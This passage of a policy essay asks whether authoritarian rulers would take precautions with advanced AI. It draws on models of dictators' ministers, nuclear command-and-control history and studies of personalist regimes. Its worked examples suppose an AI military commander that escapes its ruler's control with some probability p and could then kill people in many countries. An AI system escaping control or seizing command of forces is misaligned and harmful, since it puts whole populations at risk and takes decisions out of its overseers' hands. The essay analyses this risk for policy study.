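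A ruler who fears a foreign government will want the same systems quickly. Forethought expects armies to be cautious about autonomous weapons in normal times, but warns that poorly tested systems may seem the lesser evil in a war or under the threat of one. The *Pyrrhic victory* piece describes a ruling party in Beijing that tolerates no dissent and would hate to create a power it couldn't control, but must still compete because Americans and others are trying to build superintelligence too.

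Suppose a ruler has an AI system that could direct his air defences. His security chief wants six months to check whether its developer can give it secret orders. His defence minister says that a neighbouring country will have a similar system in three months. Both men are appealing to the ruler's wish to stay in power, so we can't predict from that wish alone whom he will listen to. Fear of rivals at home doesn't always cause delay either, since a ruler who thinks his air force officers are plotting against him may install the system immediately.

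### Able ministers and loyal ones

Rulers have long faced a similar choice when appointing ministers. *Dictators and their Viziers* (Egorov and Sonin 2011) uses a formal model to explain why many dictators surround themselves with mediocre people. In the model, an able minister can better judge which plots against the ruler are likely to succeed, so he knows when to betray him. A less able minister cannot tell a strong plot from a hopeless one, so he is safer staying loyal. Weak and vulnerable rulers therefore pick less able ministers to get loyalty.

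Threats of punishment do not solve the problem, because a dictator can punish a traitor only if he survives the betrayal. This weakens Veitch's contrast between people and AI agents. A ruler cannot threaten an AI agent with prison, but that threat also does little to deter a general who is confident of winning.

*The Loyalty-Competence Trade-Off in Dictatorships and Outside Options for Subordinates* (Zakharov 2016) models why dictators sometimes prefer incompetent subordinates. In the model, subordinates choose how loyal to be, and their loyalty affects the ruler's chance of survival. *Dictators and Their Viziers, Absent and Present* (Gehlbach) previews a model in which the minister may try to take the ruler's place. Rulers generally choose ministers who are neither too incompetent nor too competent, as Stalin did with Molotov. A very able ruler such as Atatürk can risk an able deputy. An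 inept ruler such as Idi Amin may have no regular deputy, because he would have to give a deputy too much of the spoils to prevent a coup.

None of these models is about AI, but they suggest two opposite predictions. If an advanced AI system might betray a ruler, as an extremely able minister might, insecure rulers should be the most reluctant to use it and might insist on weaker systems that they understand. That would be a real safety precaution, since they would be giving up capability. But if AI offers great ability without the risk of betrayal, as Forethought fears it might, insecure rulers like Amin have the most to gain from it, since they would not have to share any spoils with it.

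A ruler's preference for loyal people may also weaken the precautions he orders. If he chooses the head of his AI laboratory for loyalty, that person may not be able to tell whether a system is safe. The Moscow Times column *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (2013), by one of the original model's two authors, calls the model a "toy model" and says that such models are often impractical for precise estimates. The same caution applies to the example below.

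### A general or an AI commander

Suppose a ruler faces an armed uprising with foreign support. He cares only about staying in power, so he values that at 1 and every other outcome at 0. He can give command of his army to a general who has a 0.6 chance of defeating the uprising and a 0.05 chance of betraying him. If he does, his chance of staying in power is 0.6 × 0.95 = 0.57.

He can also give command to an AI system that has a 0.9 chance of defeating the uprising but escapes control with probability p. His chance of staying in power is then 0.9 × (1 − p). He prefers the AI if

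0.9 × (1 − p) > 0.57, which simplifies to p < 0.37, approximately.

He will therefore accept a risk of losing control of the AI up to seven times as high as the risk that his general betrays him. The numbers are invented, but the example shows how a ruler who badly wants to stay in power could knowingly take an enormous risk with AI.

Fear of the general explains very little of this. If the general were completely loyal, the ruler's chance with him would be 0.6, and he would still prefer the AI for any p below about 0.33. Most of his willingness to take the risk comes from the AI's better chance of winning. A democratic leader who was losing a war and cared only about winning it would make nearly the same choice. The result also depends heavily on how desperate the ruler is:

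| General's chance of winning | Ruler's chance of staying in power with the general | Ruler prefers the AI if p is below |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0.81 | 10% |
| 0.6 | 0.57 | 37% |
| 0.3 | 0.29 | 68% |

The same reasoning can also lead him to take precautions. Suppose p is 0.3 and the AI has a 0.9 chance of winning, so his chance of staying in power is 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. More testing would reduce p to 0.1, but the delay would help the rebels. He should order the tests as long as the AI's chance of winning stays above 0.7, since 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63. A ruler with no interest in anyone else's safety would then accept a drop of nearly 0.2 in his chance of winning to make loss of control less likely.

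The example treats loss of control as no worse for the ruler than a coup or a defeat, although losing control of the AI might kill him and a coup might only send him into exile. If he counts loss of control as −1, he prefers the AI only when p is below about 17%. His calculation still leaves out the harm to everyone else, which could be greater than in a coup because an AI system that escapes with control of an army could kill people in many countries.

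The example also assumes that the ruler knows p. If he believes p is 0.2 when it is really 0.5, he thinks the AI gives him a 0.72 chance of staying in power. The real chance is 0.45, so he would have been safer with the general. The example also gives him only two options, but a real ruler could keep the general and use the AI as an adviser, or require two officials to approve the AI's orders.

Finally, he makes the choice for a single battle. If the uprising still comes only once but the risks of betrayal and escape recur every year for ten years, he prefers the AI only when the yearly chance of escape is below about 9%. That limit is much lower than the 37% for a single battle, but it still allows about a 60% chance of the AI escaping within the decade. Real rulers have faced a comparable choice when deciding whether to trust their officers with the means to fire nuclear weapons.

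## Who controlled nuclear weapons in the Soviet Union, China and the United States

If fear of losing power makes authoritarian rulers careful, they should have kept tighter control of nuclear weapons than democratic leaders did. In peacetime they mostly did, and this is the best historical evidence that authoritarian rulers are cautious.

### Always and never

A government wants its nuclear weapons to work whenever it orders their use and never to go off otherwise. The political scientist Peter Feaver called this the always/never problem, as Vipin Narang recounts in a paper for the Institute for Security and Technology (2020). The two aims conflict. Suppose one officer can launch a missile, and each year there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that he does so without orders. If an order comes, there is a 1 in 100 chance that he is dead, out of contact or unwilling. Requiring two officers to act together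 cuts the chance of a wrongful launch to 1 in 100 million, but roughly doubles the chance that an ordered launch fails. Letting either officer launch alone cuts the chance of failure to 1 in 10,000, but doubles the chance of a wrongful launch. The 1 in 100 million figure assumes that the officers act independently, which two friends with the same grievance might not.

Feaver distinguished two ways of handling the conflict. Under assertive control, the top leadership keeps the power to use the weapons, so officers cannot use them without permission. The leaders might store the warheads far from the missiles or keep the codes that unlock them. Under delegated control, officers have the means and the authority to use the weapons if the leadership is cut off. A state can also start with assertive control and delegate as a crisis worsens.

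In *Command and control in emerging nuclear nations*, an article from the early 1990s, Feaver tried to work out from general principles whether new nuclear states would choose assertive control or delegation, because reliable data were scarce. He expected leaders who distrust their officers to prefer assertive control, and leaders who might have only minutes to respond to an attack to delegate. Authoritarian rulers often have more reason to distrust their officers, but many also have powerful enemies who could strike quickly.

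### Soviet control from the top

The Soviet security police helped build the country's first bomb. According to a history published by the CIA, they handled nuclear construction and could run their own research and production plants. Lavrenty Beria, their former chief, oversaw the whole project. Western histories often say that the security police also kept the first finished warheads away from the armed forces, but the evidence for this is weaker.

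A separate part of the defence ministry, the 12th Main Directorate, later had custody of the weapons. *12th Main Directorate*, a page from the Federation of American Scientists, traces the directorate to a merger after the first Soviet test in 1949, which joined the agency running the atomic project to a ministry department that studied American nuclear weapons. The directorate had its own depots, transport units and guards, so the commander of a bomber regiment did not hold the nuclear bombs for his aircraft. Even at an airbase, the directorate's troops kept the weapons until they loaded them on an aircraft that was ready to take off.

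The leadership also held launch authority at the top. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a detailed account of the Russian system, warns that almost no official information exists and relies on a few published reports. It describes roughly these steps:

1. Satellites detect missile launches, radars confirm them, and the early-warning centre sends a "missile attack" signal to the General Staff.
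2. The signal activates terminals that connect the supreme commander (the country's leader), the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff.
3. The supreme commander issues a preliminary command, which connects the communication links to the missile forces.
4. He orders a launch, and the General Staff sends out the order with the codes that release the weapons.

The Soviet supreme commander could not give the launch order without the "missile attack" signal. To strike first, he and the defence minister would have had to order the staff at the central command post to generate the signal by hand. The military leadership could therefore stop him from starting a nuclear war alone. An American president needs nobody's agreement, since the officers who receive his order verify that it came from him but do not judge whether it is wise. The authoritarian Soviet Union thus limited its leader's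 power to launch more than the democratic United States did, and this limit fits a party-based regime better than a personalist one.

A coup attempt tested the system in August 1991, when senior officials, including the defence minister, held Mikhail Gorbachev at his holiday house. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet ICBMs Called Secure During Coup* (1991) reports that Gennady Pavlov, a Soviet expert on nuclear targeting, told American lawmakers a month later that the plotters could not have fired the long-range missiles. He was less reassuring about the roughly 15,000 smaller, tactical weapons for battlefield use, which had fewer locks and were easier to move.

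When the Soviet Union broke up that December, 3,429 of its warheads were outside Russia, according to the National Security Archive's *3429 Soviet Nuclear Warheads Outside Russia at End of USSR in 1991*. Dick Cheney, then the US defence secretary, predicted that 250 or more Soviet warheads would fall into other hands, but none did. The archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents, gives much of the credit to the Nunn-Lugar programme, through which the United States paid to secure and dismantle Soviet weapons. Central custody must have helped too, because an organisation loyal to Moscow already held the warheads when the new states became independent.

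### Chinese warheads in the mountains

For most of its nuclear history, China has stored most of its warheads separately from its missiles. The main store is in the Qinling mountains of Shaanxi province, and special units would carry the warheads to missile brigades in a crisis. Only the top party leadership, acting through the Central Military Commission, can order their use. The commission is the party body that commands the armed forces, and Xi Jinping chairs it.

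This arrangement gave up speed for control, so it counts as a safety precaution. Fear of disobedient officers is one explanation for it, but China also lost little by keeping its warheads in a mountain, because it did not plan to fire them quickly. Its leaders have promised since 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first, and they long believed that a small force able to retaliate later would deter an attack. For decades they also had no early-warning network that would have allowed them to launch within minutes.

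Recent assessments suggest that the arrangement is changing. In 2024 the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute judged that China might have begun keeping a small number of warheads on missiles in peacetime. The US Defense Department's December 2025 report on China's military estimated that China had just over 600 warheads and had probably loaded more than 100 missiles into its new silo fields. It also described Chinese work on launching a counterattack on warning, before enemy warheads land. The missiles in the silos may not have warheads, but launching on warning makes little sense if the warheads are several hours away by train.

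In 2023 Xi replaced the commander and the political commissar of the Rocket Force, which operates most of China's nuclear missiles, and investigators have since pursued many other senior officers. Such distrust should lead him to move warheads further from his generals, but he appears to be moving some warheads closer, probably because he worries more that American missiles could destroy his force before he could use it. He may have added locks that outsiders can't see, but he has still accepted a risk that earlier Chinese leaders avoided.

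### American custody, delegation and locks

The United States began with strict control. President Harry Truman kept finished bombs with a civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, and said in 1948 that he did not want to have "some dashing lieutenant colonel decide when would be the proper time to drop one". According to *The Custody Dispute Over the Bomb* (Wellerstein, 2012), the country had about 1,000 bombs when Dwight Eisenhower took office in 1953, and civilians held all but a few dozen. When he left in 1961, it had about 18,000 weapons, and the armed forces held most of them.

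Eisenhower also authorised some commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons. He approved the policy in 1957, and by the end of 1959 senior commanders had detailed instructions. They could act if an attack was under way and they had no time or no means to reach the president. In January 1961 McGeorge Bundy, the new national security adviser, warned John F. Kennedy that a subordinate who could not reach the president might start a nuclear war on his own initiative. Kennedy nevertheless kept the arrangement, and Lyndon Johnson renewed it.

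Few weapons had locks to stop an officer from using them without permission. In late 1960 a group from Congress visited NATO bases in Europe with Harold Agnew, a physicist from Los Alamos. They saw American bombs on allied aircraft, guarded by one young American sentry. Agnew and engineers at the Sandia laboratory then promoted the permissive action link, a coded lock that prevents anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without authorisation. In June 1962 Kennedy ordered the locks for American weapons assigned to NATO.

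The armed forces were less keen on locks for their own weapons. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, claimed that the air force kept the unlocking code for its Minuteman missiles at eight zeros until 1977 so that the code could not delay a launch, which the air force has disputed. Until 1997, the navy's missile submarines could fire without a code from outside. This was closer to delegated control than any known peacetime arrangement in the Soviet or Chinese forces.

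Other democracies made different choices. The British air force armed its last nuclear bombs with a key like the one for a bicycle lock until it retired them in 1998, and the captain of a British missile submarine can still fire without a code from London. India, also a democracy, kept its warheads unassembled for many years, with civilian scientists holding the nuclear cores. Its politicians chose this assertive control because they wanted to keep the army out of politics and did not expect to have to fire within minutes. *Rethinking Command & Control Systems in Emerging Nuclear Nations* (Arceneaux, 2015) uses South Asia to re-examine Feaver's framework.

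### Warheads around Cuba in 1962

Soviet control looks weaker for weapons outside Soviet territory. In 1962 Khrushchev secretly sent missiles to Cuba that could reach American cities, along with roughly 100 tactical warheads for use against an invasion. The 12th Main Directorate was responsible for all work on the warheads, according to a Soviet account published by the National Security Archive.

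General Issa Pliev, the Soviet commander in Cuba, had cautious orders. In early September the defence ministry drafted an order that would have let him use tactical nuclear weapons if an invasion cut him off from Moscow, but Rodion Malinovsky, the defence minister, declined to sign it. Pliev never received written authority to use any nuclear weapon, though some Soviet veterans later said that Khrushchev had given him oral permission that summer. On 27 October, at the height of the crisis, Malinovsky sent a cable forbidding any use without Moscow's approval. He was more cautious than Eisenhower had been in his instructions to American commanders.

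But as far as historians know, the warheads had no coded locks. If American troops had landed and the radios had failed, only discipline would have kept Pliev's officers from using warheads stored a short drive from the launchers. American planners did not know the tactical warheads were there, so they could not allow for this danger. The leadership kept the legal authority to use the weapons but gave officers the physical means to use them, so its control was assertive only in law.

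Control over the submarines was looser still. Four Soviet submarines sailed towards Cuba, each with one nuclear torpedo, and their captains later gave different accounts of when they could fire it. On 27 October American destroyers dropped practice depth charges to force one submarine, B-59, to the surface. The crew was exhausted, the air was hot and foul, and the submarine had lost contact with Moscow. According to Vadim Orlov, an intelligence officer on board, the captain thought war might have begun and ordered his men to prepare the nuclear torpedo. Vasily Arkhipov, a senior officer who happened to be travelling on the submarine, helped to calm him down. Other crew members doubted that the captain had come so close to firing. Whichever account is right, Khrushchev, who wanted to keep nuclear weapons under his control, had let a captain take one where Moscow could not reach him.

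The Cuban case therefore only partly supports the argument for authoritarian caution. Moscow refused to delegate authority to use the weapons when refusing had little downside, but Khrushchev still sent them to a place where officers might have been able to use them without his permission. Tight control over officers also did not stop Khrushchev from taking the larger gamble of sending missiles to Cuba at all.

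### Perimeter and the problem of a dead leadership

Because authority was concentrated in Moscow, an American strike that killed a few leaders might have left nobody able to order the launch of thousands of missiles. The Americans dealt with the same danger by keeping a general in the air at all times from 1961 to 1990, in a command aircraft called Looking Glass, ready to take over if the command posts on the ground were destroyed. The Soviets dealt with it by building Perimeter, a system that entered service in the 1980s.

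Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future*, reconstruct how the system worked from interviews with former Soviet officers, whose accounts differ. Leaders would switch it on during a crisis. If sensors for light, radiation, pressure and ground tremors detected nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, the system checked whether it could still communicate with the General Staff. If no order to halt came within a set time, somewhere between 15 minutes and an hour, authority passed to duty officers in a deep bunker. They could then launch command rockets, which would fly over the country broadcasting launch codes to the missiles below. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces* adds that the rockets could transmit for 20 to 50 minutes and that missiles in silos could respond without action by their crews.

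Perimeter, often called a doomsday machine, may have made a mistaken war less likely. A leader who fears that he will soon be dead has a reason to fire as soon as an alarm sounds, even if it might be false. Perimeter let him wait, because retaliation would still follow if the alarm was real. Former officers told interviewers that this was its purpose, which would explain why the Soviet Union kept it secret from the Americans instead of using it to frighten them. Perimeter also meant that the rulers, who feared disobedience, did not have to delegate launch authority while they were alive.

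Soviet planners first considered a version that would have launched the command rockets automatically unless an order to stop arrived. They rejected it, and by all indications never deployed it, partly because they might have been unable to stop the system once it was running. This is the closest thing in the nuclear record to a decision about loss of control, and an authoritarian government made retaliation less certain to avoid the danger. But Western knowledge of the decision depends on former insiders. Some say that the Soviet Union never put a system of this kind into service, though Horowitz and colleagues note that these insiders may mean only a fully automatic one.

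### Distrust of officers as a reason to automate

A ruler who distrusts his officers can lock the weapons away from them or replace the officers with machines. Horowitz and colleagues suggest that a government might automate its nuclear forces so that a few trusted people could keep control of them, and that this might especially attract a regime that fears a coup. If so, the fear that led Soviet leaders to lock up their warheads could lead a later ruler to put software in control of the weapons.

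They make this suggestion only in passing. They expect a country to accept risky automation mainly when it fears that a first strike would destroy its ability to retaliate. Their examples fit this explanation better than fear of a coup. Putin presented Poseidon, a self-steering, nuclear-powered torpedo with a nuclear warhead, as an answer to American missile defences. Chinese officials, whose early-warning systems were weak, worried more about missing a real attack than about a false alarm, which gave them a reason to want AI that could detect an attack sooner. American air force generals, whose nuclear forces were more secure, said they wanted people to stay aboard nuclear bombers.

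A democracy that felt less secure might lose some of this reluctance. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) quotes two American defence writers, Lowther and McGiffin, who argued in 2019 that the United States might need an automated nuclear response system based on AI. No American government has adopted the idea, and the United States and China have since agreed that people should decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

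Replacing officers would also remove people who might notice that something was wrong. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported, with the highest confidence, that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on watch, thought the chance of a real attack was about even, but he told his superiors, correctly, that the system had malfunctioned. His judgement protected the Soviet leadership as well as everyone else, yet a ruler obsessed with obedience would have no obvious reason to want someone like him in that job.

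Automation can also repeat a leadership's mistakes. Horowitz and colleagues describe VRYAN, a KGB computer program meant to detect when the United States was nearing decisive military superiority. Intelligence officers tended to feed it reports that fitted what Soviet leaders already believed, so its results increased the leaders' fear during the war scare of 1983. The leaders, many of them trained as engineers, may have trusted the program's figures more than a human analyst's opinion. People in democracies can also trust machines too much. In 2003 American crews in Iraq shot down two friendly aircraft after believing wrong signals from their Patriot air-defence system, although people had the final say over firing.

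### Accident or disobedience?

The argument for authoritarian caution assumes that a ruler's controls also protect everyone else, but controls against disobedience do this only some of the time. In January 1966 an American bomber carrying four hydrogen bombs collided with a tanker aircraft over Palomares in Spain. The conventional explosives in two of the bombs detonated when they hit the ground and scattered plutonium over farmland. Keeping the bombs on the ground would have prevented the accident, but a coded lock would not have, because nobody was trying to use the bombs. As far as historians know, Soviet bombers did not fly routine peacetime alerts with nuclear weapons on board. Soviet leaders may have kept warheads in depots to control their officers, but doing so also made this kind of accident much less likely.

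American officials understood the difference early. In 1961 Marvin Stern, a Pentagon research official, proposed two kinds of lock to address what he called a "finite probability" of accidental detonation, according to a summary of the documents on OpEdNews. A mechanical lock could stop unauthorised use and make the weapons somewhat safer, but it would not prevent every premature use. An electronic lock could do more, but was years away. Designing a warhead that would survive a fire or a crash was a separate task that required changes inside the weapon and took American laboratories until the late 1970s.

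The Soviet requirement for a "missile attack" signal and the decision against an automatic Perimeter protected against a mistaken launch order, which is a danger to everyone. Guards, secrecy and separate chains of command mainly protected the state from its own officers. They could even hide poor handling. *Soviet nuclear support troops*, an article on a Russian military history site, says that competence and responsibility existed alongside carelessness among the troops who looked after the warheads. The article says it was just as well that secrecy kept this from the rest of the army, since soldiers on the attack had to be confident in their nuclear support. The secrecy kept up morale, but it also meant that few people outside the directorate could complain about the carelessness. Accidents in making and testing weapons are a better test of whether such a government cared about safety for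 its own sake, because disobedience was seldom the danger there.

### Sharing locks with rivals

A government that fears a rival's accidents can try to prevent them by sharing safety technology with the rival. American officials did this with the coded lock soon after adopting it. In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Pentagon's chief lawyer, described the locks in a public speech, partly so that the Soviet Union would build its own.

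*Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), by Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, compares American dealings with the Soviet Union, China, Pakistan and post-Soviet Russia to explain why such sharing happens in some cases and not others. It finds that much depends on how complex the technology is. The first locks were simple, so describing the general idea gave the Soviet Union most of what it needed and revealed little about American warheads. Later locks were built deep into the weapon. Sharing them would have required engineers from both countries to work closely together, with each side worrying about what the other might learn. That was possible with Russia in the 1990s, when weapons scientists from the two countries had come to know and trust one another.

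China asked the United States for help with coded locks for its nuclear weapons in the 1990s, and the Clinton administration refused. After 2001 the United States gave Pakistan training and equipment for guarding its weapons but withheld its most advanced locks, and Pakistani officers suspected that any American device might contain a hidden off switch. China's request is some evidence that an authoritarian government wanted a precaution it lacked, though coded locks are also the precaution that a ruler afraid of his officers would want most. The United States offered or refused the help in all four of Ding's cases, so they can't show whether an authoritarian government would share safety technology with a rival.

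## Willingness to take risks and who bears the harm

Khrushchev's gamble in Cuba shows that a ruler can be strict about obedience and reckless in other ways, so tight control over weapons isn't evidence of how much danger he will accept.

A ruler might accept a danger that most people would refuse because he likes taking risks, because other people will bear the harm, or because he expects to fall from power unless he wins. Any of these motives can lead to the same reckless act, but his behaviour at other times will depend on which one he has. A ruler who likes risk will gamble even when he is secure and would be among the victims. One who is indifferent to harm that falls on others will neglect a chemical plant in a distant province but inspect the one next to his palace. One who fears losing power may be careful for twenty years and then take an enormous risk when his rule is suddenly threatened.

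A ruler who dislikes risk may still endanger the country if most of the harm would fall on other people. Suppose that rushing an AI system into the electricity grid would bring the country and its ruler a benefit of 10 each, with a 5% chance of causing an accident. The accident would do 1,000 in harm to the country but only 20 to the ruler, through lost revenue and embarrassment. The country's expected loss is therefore 50, far more than its gain, but the ruler's is only 1, so he goes ahead. Elections change his calculation only if voters hear about the accident, blame him for it, and vote before he retires. They also do little to protect foreigners, who cannot vote.

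War can also affect leaders differently from their countries. Because it destroys lives and wealth on both sides, many theories assume that it is wasteful for everyone who decides whether to fight. Chiozza and Goemans found in *International Conflict and the Tenure of Leaders* that war is not necessarily wasteful for leaders, and that a country's political institutions strongly affect how much a conflict harms them.

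### Gambling for resurrection

A leader who can stay in power only through a lucky win is gambling for resurrection when they take a risk that is bad for the country to get that win. The leader may dislike risk as much as anyone else.

Suppose a leader is losing a war and has an untested AI system that could direct his army. If he makes peace on poor terms, he has a 20% chance of staying in office. If he uses the AI, there is a 30% chance that it wins the war and he stays in office, and a 70% chance that it fails disastrously and he loses office. He values staying in office at 1 and losing office after a disaster at 0. He values losing office after a poor peace at r, which depends on how his country treats former leaders. Making peace is worth 0.2 + 0.8r, and the gamble is worth 0.3.

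| Fate of a leader who falls after making peace | Value of peace | Value of the gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Prison or death (r = 0) | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Uncomfortable exile (r = 0.1) | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| Ordinary retirement (r = 0.5) | 0.60 | 0.30 |

The ruler uses the AI if r is below 0.125. Every row has the same odds and the same 70% chance of disaster for the country. But a ruler who was 90% sure of surviving a poor peace would never use the AI, however badly his country treated former leaders.

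Goemans (2008), in *Which Way Out?*, points out that a leader's fate depends partly on how he loses office, since a coup tends to end differently from a regular handover. Debs and Goemans (2010), in *Regime Type, the Fate of Leaders, and War*, use this idea in a formal model of bargaining between countries. In the model, leaders make more concessions for peace if the outcome has less effect on their hold on office and if losing office is less dangerous. They report that the model's predictions matched the record of which types of authoritarian government became involved in wars.

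Giving up a weapon can look dangerous to a ruler. Wilson Center's *Nuclear Weapons in International Politics* notes that two dictators who had ended their nuclear programmes, Saddam Hussein and Muammar Qaddafi, lost their regimes and their lives within about a decade. Ending the programmes may not have caused their deaths, but another dictator could easily conclude that it did. He might then refuse to slow down an AI project even if he thought it dangerous.

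### Personalist rulers and constrained ones

The political scientist Jessica Weeks compared types of authoritarian government in *Strongmen and Straw Men* (2012). She studied which countries started militarised disputes between 1946 and 1999, meaning disputes in which one state threatens, displays or uses force against another. She separated governments whose insiders could punish the leader from those in which nobody could. She also separated civilian insiders from military ones.

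Authoritarian governments with powerful civilian insiders, such as the Soviet Union after Stalin, were no more belligerent overall than democracies. Military juntas and personalist regimes started more disputes. Weeks argues that officers in a junta can restrain their leader but are more inclined to think force works. Personalist leaders face no such restraint and tend to be people more willing to use force. *The Conflict Behavior of Authoritarian Regimes* (Peceny and Butler, 2004) extended earlier research that had found a similar pattern. In that earlier research, single-party regimes were somewhat more peaceful than other authoritarian regimes, and personalist regimes were more prone to conflict.

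Nuclear weapons programmes show a similar split. Earlier studies repeatedly found that type of government made little difference to whether a country sought the bomb. In *Making It Personal*, Way and Weeks (2014) argue that these studies missed the difference because they grouped all authoritarian governments together. Their working draft, Way and Weeks (2012), covers 1946 to 2009. For most of that period, it measures personalism with eight questions, such as whether the leader personally controls the security forces and whether experts on the country considered its politburo a rubber stamp.

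Personalist regimes spent between 5.4% and 7% of their years seeking nuclear weapons, compared with between 2.1% and 2.7% for all other governments. The ranges reflect two different lists of programme dates. After the researchers adjusted for each country's number of land borders, wealth, and military and economic resources, and left out very small economies, the odds of a personalist regime seeking the bomb were about five or six times those of other governments.

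Part of that gap could come from incompetence, because a regime that keeps failing to build a bomb accumulates more years of trying. One list has Libya trying from 1970 to 2003. Way and Weeks therefore also analysed programme starts alone. In their basic model, a personalist regime was about 2.5 times as likely as another government to start a programme in a given year. If an ordinary government had a 1 in 500 chance, a personalist regime would have about a 1 in 200 chance. This estimate is rough because the data include only 15 or 17 starts, and the result is only weakly significant in some versions of the model.

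They give two main reasons for the difference. A ruler who builds a strong army has to trust generals who may turn on him, but a nuclear programme gives military power to scientists, who have no troops. He also has few colleagues who can object to the expense or to foreign sanctions. Both reasons could apply to AI, which engineers build in data centres, although a ruler might come to fear the engineers.

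This pattern is poor evidence that personalist rulers enjoy risk. Way and Weeks mention grandiose personalities, but a ruler who wants a bomb to deter an invasion is trying to reduce a risk, and a cautious ruler might do the same. The fact that nobody can overrule these leaders explains as much of the pattern as a taste for danger does.

The political scientists Jeff Colgan and Jessica Weeks (2015) argue that revolutions favour leaders willing to take great risks, and often destroy the institutions that could have restrained them afterwards. In their analysis, the higher risk of conflict after a revolution lasted mainly where it led to personalist rule, and was lower in the long run where it produced a strong ruling party.

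Some party-ruled countries also count as personalist under the eight questions. Way and Weeks classify Stalin and Mao as personalist dictators, but not Khrushchev or Jiang Zemin, who led China in the 1990s. Xi would probably score higher than Jiang, since he has removed many rivals and filled the party's top bodies with allies. In applying this evidence to China, how much higher he would score matters more than the fact that the country is authoritarian.

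McDermott (2023), in *Psychology, Leaders and New Deterrence Dilemmas*, summarises what Narang and Sagan call the personalist paradox. Personalist rulers are more likely to begin nuclear programmes but less likely to complete them, because their weak bureaucracies struggle to sustain large industrial projects. This is some reassurance about an AI race, since the most reckless rulers may be unable to build the most advanced systems, but less so if a ruler gains personal control of a state whose institutions already work, as Stalin did.

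### From wars to accidents

A leader decides to start a war, but the risk of an accident builds up through small choices that he never sees, such as an engineer's decision to shorten a test. Engineers may be cautious even under a ruler with a strong taste for risk, and a timid ruler may still frighten them into rushing to meet an unrealistic deadline.

The insiders may also be less likely to prevent accidents than wars. Members of a politburo can usually see a war coming and expect to suffer if their country loses. But they may not know that a test was shortened, and some of them may run the ministry or province that benefits from finishing early. Insiders who could stop a war could also stop the release of an AI system, but only if they knew about the danger and had no stake in the project.

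Counting disputes is also an imperfect way to measure risk-taking, because a powerful country that threatens a weak neighbour has started a dispute but may have risked very little. The count partly measures how much a government wants from its neighbours. The studies support the modest prediction that a personalist ruler who wants to take a dangerous step with AI is less likely to meet effective opposition. They don't show that he will want to take it, or that a party-based regime will run its laboratories as safely as a democracy does.

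### The fear of igniting the atmosphere

During the Second World War, physicists in the United States and Germany wondered whether a nuclear chain reaction might spread and burn the planet. A ruler's response to that possibility is an unusually good test of his attitude to risk, because the disaster would have harmed him too.

In the summer of 1942, at a meeting in Berkeley led by Robert Oppenheimer, Edward Teller suggested that a bomb might heat the air enough for nitrogen nuclei to fuse. Fusion would release energy, which would heat the surrounding air and cause more fusion. The fire could spread only if hot air gained energy from fusion faster than it lost it as radiation. Hans Bethe checked the numbers and concluded that this would not happen. Oppenheimer still took the question to Arthur Compton, who supervised the work. Compton later recalled that they had agreed to continue only if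 the chance of disaster was below about three in a million, but Bethe maintained that the calculations had ruled out such a disaster.

About 2.3 billion people were alive at the time, so a three-in-a-million chance of killing everyone equals an expected loss of about 7,000 lives, not counting anyone not yet born. If Compton remembered correctly, a few scientists working in secret chose that limit for the whole world. American voters could not object because they did not know the project existed.

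The United States tested the bomb on 16 July 1945. Germany had surrendered in May, so the Americans no longer feared a German bomb, though they were still at war with Japan. The evening before the test, Enrico Fermi offered bets on whether the explosion would ignite the atmosphere and, if so, whether it would destroy only New Mexico or the whole world. He was joking, and by then most of his colleagues considered the question settled. In a report completed in 1946, Teller and two colleagues concluded that energy losses would exceed gains at any temperature, even on pessimistic assumptions. They also wrote that the argument was complicated, that experimental data were lacking, and that more work was highly desirable.

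The German side of the story comes mainly from the 1969 memoirs of Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister. Speer writes that he asked the physicist Werner Heisenberg whether scientists could keep a chain reaction under control with absolute certainty, and got no definite answer. He says Hitler was plainly not delighted by the thought that the earth he ruled might turn into a glowing star. In the same passage, Hitler jokes that the scientists might one day set the world on fire, and adds that he would not live to see it. He may have feared losing everything he controlled, or he may have found the idea funny and remote.

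Speer, who served 20 years in prison for his crimes, is a poor witness because he wrote partly to improve his reputation. By his own account, he dropped German work on the bomb after physicists told him that a weapon would take at least three or four years, too late for the war. He doesn't attribute the decision to fear of a runaway reaction. Even if Hitler did fear a planetary fire in 1942, he might have been willing to risk one later. In March 1945, when he expected to fall, he ordered the destruction of Germany's own bridges, railways and factories.

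The two governments are therefore hard to compare. The Americans investigated the danger properly and went ahead, while the Germans left the question open and stopped for other reasons. The American calculation was sensible, but it took a few physicists a short time and did not noticeably delay the bomb, so it is weak evidence of how much the government would have given up for safety. Neither government faced the harder test of deciding whether to continue after a calculation that put the chance of disaster at one in a thousand.

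### Is China prone to an AI catastrophe?

Bill Drexel and Hannah Kelley of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, argue in *China Is Flirting With AI Catastrophe* (Foreign Affairs, 2023) that China's attitude to risk makes it the most dangerous place to develop AI. Drexel and Caleb Withers developed the argument in *Catalyzing Crisis* (CNAS, 2024), which finds an "outsized likelihood" of AI catastrophes originating in China.

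Their argument begins with the Chinese government's aim to lead the world in AI by 2030. Chinese research funding rewards bold approaches to new technology, people in China's AI industry have long been proud of their government's appetite for risk, and the public is very optimistic about AI. Earlier attempts to speed up development ended in tragedy. The worst was the Great Leap Forward, Mao's campaign to industrialise China rapidly, which led to a famine that killed tens of millions of people. CNAS adds that Chinese officials mismanage crises and censor news of accidents, and that a country slightly behind its rival may take greater risks to catch up.

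In Joe Webster's *Interview with Drexel and Kelley on Chinese AI*, Kelley says she thinks Chinese developers nearly always put the promise of a technology above its risks, and that the state then makes people forget the disasters that follow. In her view, this makes China a "hotbed for AI catastrophe", much as the Soviet Union was for nuclear catastrophe. Drexel compares American attitudes to technology with *Black Mirror*, a television series about its dangers, and Chinese attitudes with *Star Trek*. Kelley thinks hard lessons changed American attitudes, and doubts that Chinese attitudes will change soon while the country's media do not report such lessons.

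#### Appetite for risk

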